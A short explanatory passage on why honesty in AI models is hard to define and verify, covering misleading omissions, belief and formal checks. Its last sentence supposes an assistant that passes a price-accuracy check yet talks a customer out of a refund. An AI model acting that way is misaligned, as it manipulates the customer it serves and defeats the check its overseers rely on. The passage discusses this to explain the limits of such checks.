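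Whether an omission is misleading depends on what the customer already knows and wants to find out. Honesty also depends on whether the speaker believes what they say, and researchers don't agree on how to read that from a language model's internal states. Engineers can formalise parts of honesty, for example by requiring every price in an answer to match a database, but an assistant could pass that check every time and still talk a customer out of a refund.
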